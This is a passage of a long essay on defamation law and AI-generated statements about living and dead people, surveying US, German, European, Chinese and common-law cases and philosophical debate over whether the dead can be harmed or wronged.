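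*Walters* shows that a disclaimer can help when there is evidence that a particular reader saw it and took it seriously. It is a poor general defence because the same notice appears under true and false answers, so readers cannot tell from it which sentence to doubt. The Munich court added that if everyone regarded the overviews as unreliable and checked every link, the feature would be much less useful.

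Durkin also thought that search differs from a chatbot. Someone who searches for a person's net worth wants a fact and has not asked an AI to write anything. Google has described AI Overviews as "a different experience" from a chatbot, designed to carry out traditional search tasks, which supports Keene's side. But the distinction is fading because chatbots now search the Web and attach links to their answers. An answer from ChatGPT looks more like an overview than it did when the journalist used it in 2023.

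Google also pointed out that users could open the links and discover the error. Durkin replied that a citation makes a statement more convincing and gives the reader less reason to look further. The Munich court reached a similar result through an older German doctrine that people who read only a newspaper's front page may take a complete statement there at face value, even if the article inside would correct it. UTS (2026), in a commentary on the Munich case, argues that users should not have to know that a search engine's summaries are unreliable.

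Developers can also argue that the claimant or somebody else provoked the error, which is a good argument when it fits the facts. A researcher who spends an hour coaxing an accusation out of a chatbot has not been misled, and Volokh distinguishes such people from readers who were deceived. But the argument does not fit an ordinary search such as "Jimmy Keene net worth". In the German case the query contained the word "scam", but *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that Google's own autocomplete function had suggested it. A developer using this defence will need a record of the conversation.

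If any false sentence could lead to a lawsuit, a cautious company might also stop its model from discussing living people, and voters would lose a quick way to learn what a senator has done. American courts have often favoured dismissing weak defamation claims early for a similar reason, to give speakers room for honest error. Google cited such decisions in Delaware, but Adams found that they did not raise the standard Starbuck had to meet at the outset. The Munich court gave little weight to the risk of losing useful tools, because people can use the internet without AI summaries and Google can check the summaries.

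That answer is more persuasive for overviews than for chatbots, which often write without a source to check. It is also more persuasive for accusations of crime than for other statements about a person. A model that checked only accusations of crime could still discuss the senator's votes freely.

### The open question of Section 230

American online services have another possible defence. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, a court may not treat such a service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed by a Facebook post can therefore sue the writer but usually not Facebook. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it.

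A model composes its own sentences, which suggests that its developer is at least partly responsible for them. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion that includes Volokh, argues that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The best counterargument is that a model works from other people's text, and a faithful summary of a web page adds little to it. That argument might protect an answer that quotes an accusation word for word, but it would not obviously protect the overviews about Keene, because the page they cited did not contain the accusation.

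No ruling has settled whether Section 230 protects AI companies from liability for what their systems generate. Google did not cite Section 230 among its three grounds when it asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's claim. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) discusses *Bouck*, an advertising case in which a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. That decision came early in the case and does not bind other courts.

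### What the law asks of a model

To stay within these rules, a model should not accuse an identifiable living person of serious wrongdoing unless it has a source that is about that person and supports the accusation. Keene's case and the Munich case both show that a link beside the answer is not enough. Adding "reportedly" is not safe either, because a person who repeats a defamatory claim can be liable for it much as the original speaker is.

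A model's wording has to match its source closely and distinguish between an accusation, a settlement and a finding. In the two lawsuits that brought Volokh's count to nine, the founder of a cryptocurrency business objected to answers from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. A federal court had found that he sold securities without registering them, but had made no finding on the accusation of fraud. He settled the case without admitting or denying fraud. The chatbots allegedly wrote that a court had held him responsible for deception or fraud. Volokh observes that newspapers often face complaints of this type.

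Complaints should also change what a system does. Once a person reports a false accusation, the developer can no longer say it had no warning, and it should check what else the system writes about that name. Europeans can also complain under data protection law, which has different requirements.

Much of what can go wrong in a generated account lies outside defamation law. A wrong birthday seldom damages anyone's reputation, and a correct home address is not defamatory even though it can put somebody in danger. Readers can also draw an unfair conclusion that the text does not state. The publishers in Munich objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected payments unethically, but neither overview contained that claim. The court held that it could not prohibit a conclusion that readers might draw unless the text made that conclusion inevitable.

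The largest gap in defamation law is its treatment of true statements about a person's past. One of the four overviews in Keene's original complaint stated that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", and the claim over that overview did not go forward, probably because the statement was close enough to the truth, even though his record no longer includes the conviction. Some countries have separate rules on spent convictions, but defamation cases mostly depend on whether a damaging statement is true, and seldom on how much of an account it should fill. If a system had written three sentences about R. during his lifetime, one of them about the burglary, he would probably have lost a defamation suit over it.

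## What the law protects after death

Suppose a system confuses R., now dead, with the man in prison and calls R. a murderer. An English or American court would not hear a defamation claim on R.'s behalf. A German court might forbid the developer to repeat the statement, and a Chinese court might hold the developer liable to R.'s children.

### The common-law rule

In nearly all common-law countries, whose law grew largely out of the decisions of English judges, nobody can sue for defamation over a statement that first appeared after the person it describes had died. The rule comes from a Latin maxim, *actio personalis moritur cum persona*, meaning that a personal claim dies with the person. In 1934 the UK Parliament dropped the maxim for most claims in England, so the estate of someone hurt in a car crash can now sue the driver, but kept it for defamation. In a 2017 brief, the Media Legal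 Defence Initiative, a press-freedom group, found similar rules in Australia, New Zealand, India, Hong Kong and Singapore.

The maxim explains why an existing claim ends at death. In *R v Ensor*, an 1887 libel case at Cardiff, Mr Justice Stephen gave the classic reason for refusing claims over statements made after death: "The dead have no rights and can suffer no wrongs." He thought libel law protects living people from writing that exposes them individually to hatred or ridicule, not from all writing that causes them pain. On this view, a widow pained by lies about her dead husband has no claim, because the lies are not about her.

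Philosophers dispute whether the dead can be wronged, but there are also practical reasons to bar lawsuits over a dead person's reputation. In the Scottish case *Broom v Ritchie* (1904), Lord Kincairney observed that about half of history consists of "what might be called defamation of the dead". He accepted that clearing a dead person's name might be a sacred duty, but thought people could do it without asking a court for money. Evidence is also a problem, because the person who knew best whether the accusation was true cannot testify or be cross-examined.

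Reformers have tried several times to change the rule. Easton recounts in *Deathly lacuna* that in 1975 an official English committee recommended protecting the dead, and that in 1991 another advised against it, partly because of the problem of evidence. In 2012 Parliament considered and rejected letting close relatives sue over statements made within a year of a death. American courts have left the question to legislatures. In *Gillikin v. Bell* (1961), the Supreme Court of North Carolina held that the state's legislature could create such a claim but that judges would not. Few legislatures have shown much interest, and a 2023 Vermont bill did not get past its committee.

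### Limits and old statutes

Relatives can sue if the statement defames them too, but a family tie alone is not enough. Scottish courts give the example of a statement about a dead man which implies that his children are illegitimate. When a biographer claimed that the actor Errol Flynn had been a Nazi spy, Flynn's daughters sued for defamation and invasion of privacy, and a California appeals court upheld the dismissal (Metroforensics, *Can a Writer Be Sued for Libeling the Dead?*, 2017). Likewise, R.'s children would have no claim if a system called their father a murderer, unless it also said that they had helped him hide the body.

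The law varies on whether a defamation claim over statements made during a person's lifetime survives their death. In a 2013 English case, the claimant died after the hearing but before judgment, and the judge ruled that there was no longer any legal basis for giving one. In Ireland the claim passes to the estate, which can recover financial losses but nothing for the dead person's distress. California and New Jersey also let the claim survive. English law has a separate claim of malicious falsehood, which Easton says can extend to lies about the dead. The claimant must prove both falsity and malice, and can usually recover only financial losses.

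Rhode Island is the only US state that gives the dead some civil protection against defamation, according to the Vermont Legislative Research Service's *Defamation of Deceased Report* (2025). Its 1974 statute covers defamatory obituaries and similar accounts in newspapers or on radio and television, but only within three months of the death. A chatbot is none of these, and no court appears to have considered whether the statute could apply to one. It would more clearly apply to a newspaper that printed an AI-generated obituary.

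Some states also have much older laws on libelling the dead. Texas and Utah still had statutes in 2017 that defined libel to include defaming a dead person, but if only Rhode Island allows a civil claim, relatives cannot sue under these definitions. Other statutes make libelling the dead a crime, an idea that comes from the Star Chamber, a secretive English court that dealt with a libel against a dead Archbishop of Canterbury in the early seventeenth century. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Criminal defamation laws are 19th century holdover* explains that the court punished libels, true or false, as threats to public order. An insult to a dead man could still lead his family to fight a duel. Writing in Reason after the musician Prince died in 2016, Eugene Volokh knew of no prosecution for libelling the dead in the previous thirty years and doubted that the laws were constitutional.

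### Germany and the Mephisto case

A dispute over a novel did much to shape German law on the dead. Klaus Mann, who had left Germany when the Nazis came to power, published *Mephisto* in Amsterdam in 1936. Its central character, Hendrik Höfgen, is an actor who betrays his political beliefs to make a career under the regime. Mann modelled him on Gustaf Gründgens, a famous actor who had been his friend and was briefly married to his sister. Höfgen resembles Gründgens in appearance, roles and official posts, but Mann also invented discreditable episodes for him.

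A West German publisher announced the novel in August 1963, and Gründgens died that October. His adopted son and sole heir sued to stop publication. A Hamburg court rejected the claim, and the publisher released the book. A higher court first ordered the publisher to add a foreword explaining that the characters were largely imaginary, and later banned publication. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1968, and the publisher complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the ban violated artistic freedom.

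In *BVerfGE 30, 173* (1971), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the right to develop one's personality freely belongs only to the living, because it requires a person who can still act. The state's duty to protect human dignity, however, continues after death, since a guarantee of dignity would mean little if others could degrade a person as soon as he died. A court must therefore weigh the dead person's dignity against artistic freedom, considering how far the author has turned the real person into a fictional one and how badly any falsification damages his memory. The judges divided evenly on whether the lower courts had struck this balance correctly, so the court could not find a violation and the ban stood.

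The German courts also held that the need for protection fades along with the memory of the dead person and the interest in an undistorted picture of their life, but they set no number of years. *Mephisto* has been on open sale in Germany since the 1980s, although Forschung Frankfurt's *Literatur und Verfassungsrecht* (2011) described it as formally still banned.

Only people with a recognised right to act for the dead person, normally close relatives, can bring such a claim. In 2021 somebody asked a Bavarian court to have a plaque at the Flossenbürg concentration camp memorial covered up. The plaque commemorates Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a theologian whom the Nazis killed. The court refused because the applicant had no recognised right to act for Bonhoeffer (VG Regensburg's *Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Verhüllung einer Gedenktafel für Dietrich Bonhoeffer* (2021)).

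Germany also makes it a crime to disparage the memory of a dead person, with a penalty of up to two years in prison or a fine under section 189 of its Criminal Code. The insult must be grave, and prosecutors normally need a request from a relative. They can act without one in some cases where the person died as a victim of the Nazis or another tyranny. The offence requires intent, so a claim invented by a model would not by itself make anyone at the developer guilty.

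### The dispute over Anna Hájková's research

Anna Hájková, a historian at the University of Warwick, studies sexuality during the Holocaust. She researched the case of a Jewish prisoner whom a female guard at a Hamburg camp had fallen in love with. Some survivors believed the two had a sexual relationship. Another denied it, as does the prisoner's daughter. Hájková treated the case as evidence of how prisoners used sex to survive and of how other prisoners judged them for it.

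The mother died in 2010. In 2014 Hájková told the daughter by email that she would shorten the mother's surname, but in 2019 publicity for Hájková's lectures in Germany gave the full name, and she promoted one lecture with a photograph. The daughter, who lives in Australia, sued in Frankfurt. Although Hájková was based in Britain, the court accepted the case because the web pages were visible in Germany.

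Zeller Seyfert's *Regional Court Frankfurt am Main* (2020), an account by the daughter's lawyers, gives the court's reasons. A person's sexual life belongs to the core of her private sphere, so it did not matter whether the claim was true. The protection also did not lapse after ten years, because that limit covers only the commercial value of a dead person's name and image.

The lawyers say the court forbade Hájková to assert the relationship at all. New Fascism Syllabus' *In Support of Difficult History*, a defence of Hájková by two fellow historians, says the court barred only the real name and the photograph, and let her publish the research if she concealed the woman's identity. Times Higher Education's *Research misconduct ruling on historian’s Holocaust affair claim* (2021) also gives this narrower account of the injunction.

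The court still fined Hájková €4,000 because material naming the woman remained online. After the daughter complained to Warwick, a university panel found research misconduct, saying that there was insufficient evidence of a physical relationship and that Hájková had not obtained ethical approval beforehand. Her defenders say the university's ethics board approved the work in 2017. The journal *German History* temporarily withdrew her article, but it appeared in a 2021 issue.

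Tettenborn (2021), in *Historians must be free to defame the dead*, argues that Hájková openly said her evidence was far from conclusive, and that historians have to work with rumours as well as proven facts. He is right that a rule against publishing uncertain claims about the dead would prevent historians from writing much of the history of people who left few records. The broken promise is harder to defend, because Hájková's argument about stigma among prisoners did not depend on the woman's surname or face, and using a pseudonym would have weakened it little.

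A pseudonym is less useful when the subject held power, because a profile of an official is of little value if readers cannot know who he was. Oscar Toepffer made a career in Hamburg's school administration during the Nazi period and was briefly the city's senator for education. His granddaughter took a historian to court for quoting Toepffer's private wartime letters and diaries in a published profile, and in 2023 the case was heading for a further appeal (Geißlinger, 2023). Hájková's defenders allege that Germany developed its protection of the dead partly to shield the reputations of dead Nazis.

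### Strasbourg and relatives' private life

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain and Germany. Article 8 protects private and family life, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression. In cases about defamation of the dead, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has mostly asked whether the statement affects the private life of a living relative.

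The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Putistin v. Ukraine* (2013). Mikhail Putistin played in the "Death Match" of 1942, in which a team of mostly professional footballers from Kyiv beat a team from the German air force. The Germans later sent him to a concentration camp. In 2001 a newspaper interviewed the producer of a planned film, who said that four of the players had been executed and that the others had collaborated with the Gestapo. Putistin's son asked the Ukrainian courts to order a correction and lost.

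The Strasbourg court accepted that damage to a dead relative's reputation can, in certain circumstances, affect a living person's private life and identity, but it found no violation. The article did not name Putistin, and his name was too small to read on the match poster printed beside it. Only a reader who already knew he had played could connect him with the accusation, so the effect on his son was remote. This defence would not apply to a chatbot's answer to a question about a named man.

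The court had also suggested in *Mizzi v. Malta* (2011) that the passage of time matters. The son of a dead prime minister had won a defamation case against a journalist, and the court found that the ruling breached the journalist's freedom of expression. Judge Bratza added that a dead person's reputation must carry less weight as the years pass, much as the German courts had held.

Two days after the Polish president Lech Kaczyński died in a plane crash in 2010, a Slovak television channel broadcast a commentary on his politics. At the end, the speaker said they did not pity the Poles but envied them. Slovakia's broadcasting regulator fined the channel €5,000 for violating the dead president's dignity. In *MAC TV s.r.o. v. Slovakia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that the fine breached Article 10 because the Slovak authorities had not shown that it was necessary. The court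 awarded the company €17,750 in damages and costs.

The judges in *MAC TV v. Slovakia* avoided the question of whether protecting a dead person's reputation is a legitimate reason to restrict speech. McCully (2017), in *Case Law, Strasbourg, MAC TV v Slovakia*, criticised them for leaving this unclear. He had helped write the Media Legal Defence Initiative's brief in the case, so he was not neutral, but the criticism is fair. A year earlier, in *Genner v. Austria*, the court had upheld a criminal penalty for a verbal attack on a dead person after a relative brought a private prosecution. In *M.L. v. Slovakia* (2021), it sided with a mother over press reports about her dead son.

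### China, data protection and digital replicas

Article 994 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, expressly protects a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and remains. The spouse, children and parents can sue anyone who harms these. If there is no spouse or child and the parents are dead, other close relatives can sue. The article sets no fixed term, so in practice protection lasts as long as an eligible relative is alive.

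A separate article of China's Civil Code protects the reputations of "heroes and martyrs" when an attack on them harms the public interest, and seriously insulting one has also been a crime since 2021. Zhao had already warned in *Legal Cases on Posthumous Reputation and Posthumous Privacy* (2014) that laws of this kind can serve to censor history. He notes that Thailand and Turkey have specific rules against defaming dead monarchs or political leaders. Under such laws, a historian who asks who ordered a massacre is at greater legal risk than someone who spreads lies about a neighbour.

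Data protection law gives the dead much less protection. Under Recital 27 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the regulation does not apply to the personal data of dead people, but member states may make their own rules. Denmark, for example, extends protection for ten years after death. Living relatives keep their own rights, so an account of R. that gives his daughter's address contains her personal data.

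Several American states have recently passed laws on *digital replicas*, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of a person's voice or appearance. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, an article in the California Law Review, describes two of them. New York's 2020 law covers people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument, so it would not cover R., a bus driver. Louisiana's 2022 law lets a person's successors block unauthorised commercial use of that person's identity for fifty years after death. Both laws treat identity as property. They could matter to a company that sells a talking imitation of a dead singer, but they do little about written accounts, such as a false biography of the singer, because these use neither her voice nor her face.

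### Free inquiry and relatives' peace

The case of Jimmy Savile, a British television presenter who sexually abused children over decades, shows a benefit of the common-law rule. The Media Legal Defence Initiative reports that newspapers held back the story during his lifetime because he threatened to sue. Savile died on 29 October 2011, and ITV broadcast his victims' accounts on 3 October 2012. Under the one-year amendment that Parliament rejected, his close relatives could have sued over that programme. ITV might have won by proving the accounts true, but the cost of such a defence had already deterred the newspapers.

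*Defaming the Dead* (Turley, 2007) criticizes the rule because it protects any claim about a dead person, however malicious or untrue. Its examples involve famous people such as Winston Churchill, who has plenty of defenders against the books that call him a murderous conspirator. False claims can hurt an ordinary family more because it is less able to answer them. When the Daily Mail called the late Marxist scholar Ralph Miliband "the man who hated Britain" in 2013, his son, who then led the Labour Party, could answer in the national press. R.'s children could not, and many people in their town might read only the false account.

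The argument from history does not justify everything that the rule permits. A historian who publishes an uncertain accusation has usually found some evidence, which other historians can examine, but a model that attributes to R. a murder committed by another man has found none. The common law permits both because the threat of a lawsuit would deter careful historians as well as liars. But a developer can stop its model from inventing crimes without discouraging anyone from investigating real ones.

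The German approach has a different weakness, because it can give one relative control over a true account that also matters to other people. Hájková's defenders argued that treating a possible lesbian relationship as an insult to a woman's memory reinforces the stigma Hájková was studying. Relatives also disagree with one another, and a court that hears from a daughter may never learn what the dead woman's friends or fellow prisoners would have wanted.

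### One model in many countries

A newspaper in Ohio can mostly write with only Ohio law in mind, but a chatbot gives similar answers in Ohio, Frankfurt and Shanghai. The Frankfurt court took Hájková's case because people there could open the pages, and it would probably reason the same way about a public AI summary of a dead person's life.

If a developer applied the strictest law everywhere, relatives in one country could block true accounts for readers in all the others, and laws that shield dead rulers would also apply worldwide. If it applied the most permissive law, its model could write any accusation about any dead person. It could also vary the answers by country, as search engines do with some results, but users can quickly share a paragraph across borders. Whichever approach it chooses, relatives will write to the company, including those who have no right to sue.

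The conflict between countries' laws is narrower than it first appears. A false murder accusation against R. would be unlawful in some countries and lawful in others, but no country requires a model to make it, so refusing to invent accusations creates no legal conflict. For a disputed claim about someone who held power, a model can say who makes it and how good the evidence is. That would satisfy most historians, though not every government that protects a dead leader. Intimate facts about a private individual are harder to handle, because the Frankfurt court held that truth is no defence. The model can often leave out the name, as Hájková had promised to do, but not when the user has asked about that person by name.

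R.'s burglary is harder to classify. It happened, and it came out in a public court, so it is not intimate in the way a person's sexual life is. His children could not sue over a mention of it in England, and in Germany they would have to show that the mention seriously degraded him or distorted the picture of his life. One sentence in a long obituary would hardly do that, though one sentence in a three-sentence obituary might come closer. The *Mephisto* judgment gives no measure of how much space a true fact may take.

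## Whether the dead can be wronged

Mr Justice Stephen took a side in a very old dispute when he declared in 1887 that the dead can suffer no wrongs. Around 300 BC the Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it has not come while we exist, and once it has come we no longer exist. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, shows how the same reasoning applies to anything that happens after a death. If a lie told after a man's death harms him, it presumably harms him at some time. It cannot harm him after his death, because he no longer exists, and it seemingly cannot harm him before, because nobody has told it yet. Most of the debate assumes that death ends a person completely, since an afterlife would remove the puzzle.

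Three cases help to compare the answers. A hotel night porter dies leaving no relatives, and years later a former guest falsely writes that the porter stole from the rooms. A retired teacher dies, and within a month an old colleague truthfully tells her neighbours that she had hidden a drinking problem for years. Richard III of England, who died in 1485, is said to have had his two young nephews murdered in the Tower of London. Most historians are sceptical of attempts to clear him, according to *Speaking of the Dead*, a philosophical paper on posthumous slander, and the third case assumes the accusation is true.

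### Harm that nobody feels

The lie may harm the porter even though he will never hear of it, contrary to many people's first thought. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the example of a living man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are polite to his face. If he never finds out, he never suffers, yet most people would say something bad is happening to him. Nagel thought discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, not the other way round.

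Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, imagined somebody libelling him in a distant part of the country. Hundreds of strangers would despise him, but he would never learn of it. He thought the libel would still harm his interest in a good reputation, and he asked why his death should make any difference.

It may matter that the betrayed man exists and the porter does not. Heathwood discusses the principle behind this objection, that something can be bad in itself for a person at a given time only if the person exists at that time. Under this principle, the cause of a harm can still come before the person exists. A company that dumps toxic waste near a house can harm a child born there two years later, but the child has to exist to fall ill.

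### Harming the person who lived

At first, in the 1970s, Feinberg argued that the lie harms the interest itself, which can outlast the person who had it. He gave up this view in *Harm to Others* (1984) because it treated each interest as if it were "a little person in its own right". He then held that the victim is the person who was once alive, a position George Pitcher also defended in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984).

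*George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) summarises Pitcher's argument that the dead can be wronged. Pitcher distinguished the *ante-mortem person*, who lived, from the *post-mortem person*, who does not exist, and argued that anyone who wrongs the dead wrongs the ante-mortem person. He defined an event as harming someone when it is contrary to one or more of their more important desires or interests. Suppose a scientist spends his career trying to earn a name for honesty, and after his death a jealous rival persuades everyone that he faked his data. The rival has defeated something the living scientist cared about.

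Feinberg held that such a harm begins when the person acquires the interest. On his view, the scientist was already worse off in mid-career because of a lie his rival would tell decades later. This looks like backward causation, but both men denied that it was.

Heathwood explains why with the example of Mia, who smokes a cigarette today and announces that it is her last. In five years she smokes another. The second cigarette means that the first was not her last, though it does not physically change the first. Whether a claim about the future is true depends on what happens later, and so does whether a desire about the future is satisfied. Similarly, the rival's lie makes it true that the scientist's desire for a lasting good name was going to be frustrated. If having a frustrated desire is bad for a person while he has it, then it was bad for the scientist during his life, even though no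 event caused an earlier one.

The argument's weak point is the assumption that a frustrated desire is bad for someone who never feels the frustration. James Stacey Taylor, in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012), accepts that later events can make earlier descriptions true, but thinks Pitcher's defenders still have to show that harm works this way. Taylor also defends hedonism, the view that only experiences such as pleasure and pain are good or bad for us in themselves. Hedonists reject the assumption for the living as well as the dead, so showing that later events can make earlier descriptions true will not persuade them.

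Hauskeller objects that if it is already true that somebody will destroy an author's masterpiece after her death, then the future is fixed and nobody could prevent the destruction. This does not follow, because something that will happen is not necessarily inevitable. *Speaking of the Dead* therefore describes the scientist's project as one that "wasn't going to succeed" rather than one "doomed to fail".

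Another of Hauskeller's objections is harder to answer. Suppose the book's destruction makes the author's life worse, the discovery of a copy two centuries later makes it good after all, and in another thousand years everybody has forgotten her. Pitcher could reply that her life had one value all along and that later generations learn what it was. But that value would still depend on events a thousand or a million years after her death, which is hard to believe.

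Pitcher's definition of harm is also too broad. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* calls it "false and useless". The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger and strongly wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers years later and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit's life has not gone better. One remedy is to count only desires about one's own life, which would still include the desire for a good name.

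A further problem is that the dead no longer have any desires. Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster when he turned fifty. If the son no longer wants to by then, nobody harms him by leaving him at home. Defenders of posthumous harm may answer that the son changed his mind and the dead did not, but Heathwood points out that we would also ignore the boy's wish if a blow to the head had made him lose it. Nobody seems to have a fully satisfactory reply to this.

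On this account, the lie harms the porter if he cared how people would remember him, even though he left no family. The truth harms the teacher for the same reason, since she spent years trying to keep her drinking private. But Richard may have wanted posterity to think him innocent, in which case the truth harms him too. Pitcher's definition does not distinguish a wish for privacy from a murderer's wish to escape blame. Some philosophers therefore exclude desires for things not worth wanting, which might remove Richard's wish and keep the teacher's. This is reasonable, but we then need something other than the theory of harm to judge which wishes deserve respect.

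*Speaking of the Dead* concludes from Pitcher's and Feinberg's account that if the victim is the person who lived, the date of death is irrelevant. A scandalous lie about Cleopatra is then as serious as one about Diana, Princess of Wales, apart from the distress to Diana's family. German courts, by contrast, reduce protection as memory of the person fades. The paper concedes that most people care little what strangers they cannot picture will think of them centuries later. Richard probably did not care what anyone would think of him in the twenty-first century, and if so, he had little or no interest that a modern historian could defeat.

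### Kant on a good name

Immanuel Kant had defended a similar idea in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He wrote that someone who falsely repeats something evil about him in a hundred years' time injures him now. He treated a good name as a kind of possession that a person keeps after death, and held that anyone may defend it, not only relatives and friends. Oster (2020) points out in *Theories of reputation* that Kant's idea of human dignity also helps to explain why German courts protect the dead.

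On Kant's view, the false story wrongs the porter even if he never cared about his reputation. *Speaking of the Dead* finds this plausible because we would think the same of a living man. A person who spreads lies about a neighbour who does not mind still fails to treat him with the respect he is due.

Kant held that people may make well-founded accusations against the dead, so he would let the historian accuse Richard. His discussion is less helpful about the teacher, because her drinking was a misfortune at least as much as a fault, and he left it unclear how complete our record of other people's failings should be.

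Kant also thought it undeniable that a person who no longer exists can still have a claim on us, but he admitted that he could not explain how. *Speaking of the Dead* separates two ideas in his discussion. The first is that we should judge people correctly because moral judgements are worth getting right, which someone can accept even if they think the dead cannot be injured at all. The second is that a false judgement wrongs the dead person, which requires the explanation Kant could not give. Pitcher's account of the ante-mortem person is one possible explanation.

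### Denying that the dead are victims

Ernest Partridge thought no such explanation was possible. "Nothing happens to the dead," he wrote in 1981, because nobody can alter a moment of a completed life. He agreed with Feinberg that libel in a distant place and libel after death must be treated alike, but he concluded that neither harms its victim, so long as the distant libel never affects him. His view is consistent, but it means giving up the widespread belief that Nagel's betrayed man is badly off.

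Joan Callahan also denied posthumous harm. In "On Harming the Dead" (1987), she argued that if a lie told after somebody's death harms him before it, the liar must be to blame before telling the lie. That objection is weak because, as Raymond Belliotti replied, we can blame people only once they have acted, even if the harm occurred earlier.

All three sceptics can still explain why people feel they owe something to the dead. While alive, we care about what will happen to our children, work and property after we die, and we set up practices such as wills to protect them. Partridge's example was Alfred Nobel, who left his fortune to fund prizes because he expected later generations to carry out his wishes. If those generations had taken the money, reasoning that Nobel could no longer be harmed, they would have had less reason to trust that anyone would respect their own wills.

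Luper (2004), in *Posthumous harm*, objects that if events after our death cannot harm us, it is irrational to care what happens to our reputations or projects then. Partridge has a good answer for projects, since Nobel could value science for its own sake and want it to flourish without him. His answer is less convincing for reputations. The porter's wish not to be thought a thief was about himself, and he had no children who might be embarrassed.

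A position between Pitcher's and Partridge's is that we can wrong the dead without harming them. Hauskeller compares harming to kicking, which requires somebody to be there, and wronging to remembering, which does not. A guest who lies about the porter treats him unjustly, just as a historian can treat Richard fairly, though neither affects the man described. Many people find this easier to accept than posthumous harm. It does not entirely avoid Epicurus's objection, however, because one may also ask how a person who does not exist can have a right that others can violate.

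The law is no more consistent than these intuitions. The common law lets anyone lie about the dead, yet it enforces their wills and does not let people treat corpses as they please. Don Herzog, a legal scholar and political theorist at the University of Michigan, starts from this inconsistency in *Defaming the Dead* (2017). He argues that people have interests that survive them and that the law should take the reputations of the dead seriously too.

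A sceptic can reply that the law of wills serves people who are planning their own estates, and that rules about corpses spare the feelings of relatives. But it would be odd to say that mutilating the porter's body does nothing to the porter and only offends the public. Anyone who finds that description inadequate should also find it inadequate for a lie about him. The comparison shows that the intuition is strong, but it doesn't explain how a dead man can be a victim.

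### Grief, trust and truth

Some reasons not to lie about the dead hold even if Partridge is right. In *Limits to the Freedom of Expression about the Past*, the historian De Baets (2021) rejects the view that the dead themselves suffer when somebody disrespects their memory, and finds it more plausible that their close relatives and society as a whole do.

Relatives' grief is the most obvious of these reasons, and it applies most strongly to the teacher's case. Her colleague has told the neighbours something they did not need to know, at a time when her family may be least able to bear it. But grief is a poor guide to whether an account is true or fair. It does not protect the porter, and a true account of a relative's crimes may distress a family as much as a false one. *Speaking of the Dead* accepts that hurting a widow is wrong but insists that this wrongs her, not her husband.

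The living also have an interest in trusting that others will remember them fairly. De Baets calls the resulting principle the "Golden Rule for the Dead", which is to treat the dead as you would want others to treat you after your death. This does cover the porter, since anyone might die without a family. The rule also has to forbid lies that are likely to go undetected. Even if a lie that nobody ever exposes cannot weaken anyone's trust, people cannot rely on a practice that permits all such lies.

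The golden rule is less definite about true statements. Most people would want others to keep quiet about a hidden drinking problem. A king might want the same silence about a murder, but the murdered boys would presumably have wanted it made known, and the rule applies to them too. So the rule cannot mean that each dead person gets the account they would have chosen.

Readers' interest in the truth is reason enough to condemn the lie about the porter, without any appeal to him or to a family. It also supports publishing the truth about Richard, because people cannot understand his reign or judge his successors without it. It gives little support to the teacher's colleague. While the teacher was still working, her pupils' parents might have had reason to know that she drank, but *Speaking of the Dead* observes that this kind of need normally ends when the person dies, unless someone innocent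 would otherwise take the blame.

Together, these reasons cover all three cases reasonably well, but they leave out that the lie about the porter seems unfair to *him*. If only readers' beliefs mattered, calling him a thief would be no worse than giving the wrong year for the hotel's construction, as long as the two errors misled people equally.

### De Baets on memory and history

De Baets thinks the dead deserve respect. In his view, they cannot have human dignity, because they are no longer human beings, but they have a "posthumous dignity", which is why archaeologists treat even prehistoric skeletons with care. He is much more cautious about protecting what people think of the dead. By "the memory of the dead" he means a set of ideas the living hold about a dead person, which usually gives them some peace of mind, though an accurate history can disturb it.

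De Baets therefore starts from freedom of expression. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, allows states to restrict speech only for a short list of purposes, which does not include respect for the memory of the dead. Such respect can qualify only as part of the "rights or reputations of others", and De Baets takes "others" to mean living relatives. He would strongly protect opinions about the past but hold people responsible for factual statements made maliciously or recklessly. He also accepts that even a true statement may invade a family's privacy.

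De Baets proposes that close relatives should normally have one to two years after a death to sue. If they could sue for as long as they lived, a child born in the year a parent died might do so in their nineties, and nobody could safely write recent history. He bases the limit on the usual length of mourning. His evidence for that length is thin, since it includes a study that interviewed bereaved people for two years, and their grief may have lasted longer. The limit is still a sensible compromise, but it is a rule for courts and does not imply that a lie is harmless once the time to sue has passed.

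The period should be shorter for powerful public figures. A week after the former French president François Mitterrand died in 1996, his doctor published a book revealing that Mitterrand had concealed his cancer while in office. French courts banned it. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the book had breached medical confidentiality and deepened the family's grief. But it found that continuing the ban was no longer justified months after publication, when 40,000 copies had sold and the text was on the internet. The teacher's drinking and Mitterrand's cancer were both private health matters, but voters had reason to want to know about the cancer.

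De Baets would allow more time when the dead were victims of genocide or similar crimes. Families may wait years to learn what happened, and anyone who denies the crime implies that the survivors are lying. In such cases, respect for the dead and the search for historical truth support each other.

### Agreement about lies, disagreement about truths

No one in this debate defends the guest who invented the thefts. Pitcher and Feinberg would say the guest harmed the porter as he was when alive, if the porter cared about his reputation. Kant would say the guest wronged the porter whether or not he cared. Partridge would say the guest damaged a practice everyone relies on. A reader can reject all three explanations and still object that the guest misled people. Flattering inventions have fewer opponents because they need not go against anything the dead person wanted. But they also mislead readers,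 and Kant's concern for correct moral judgement counts against them.

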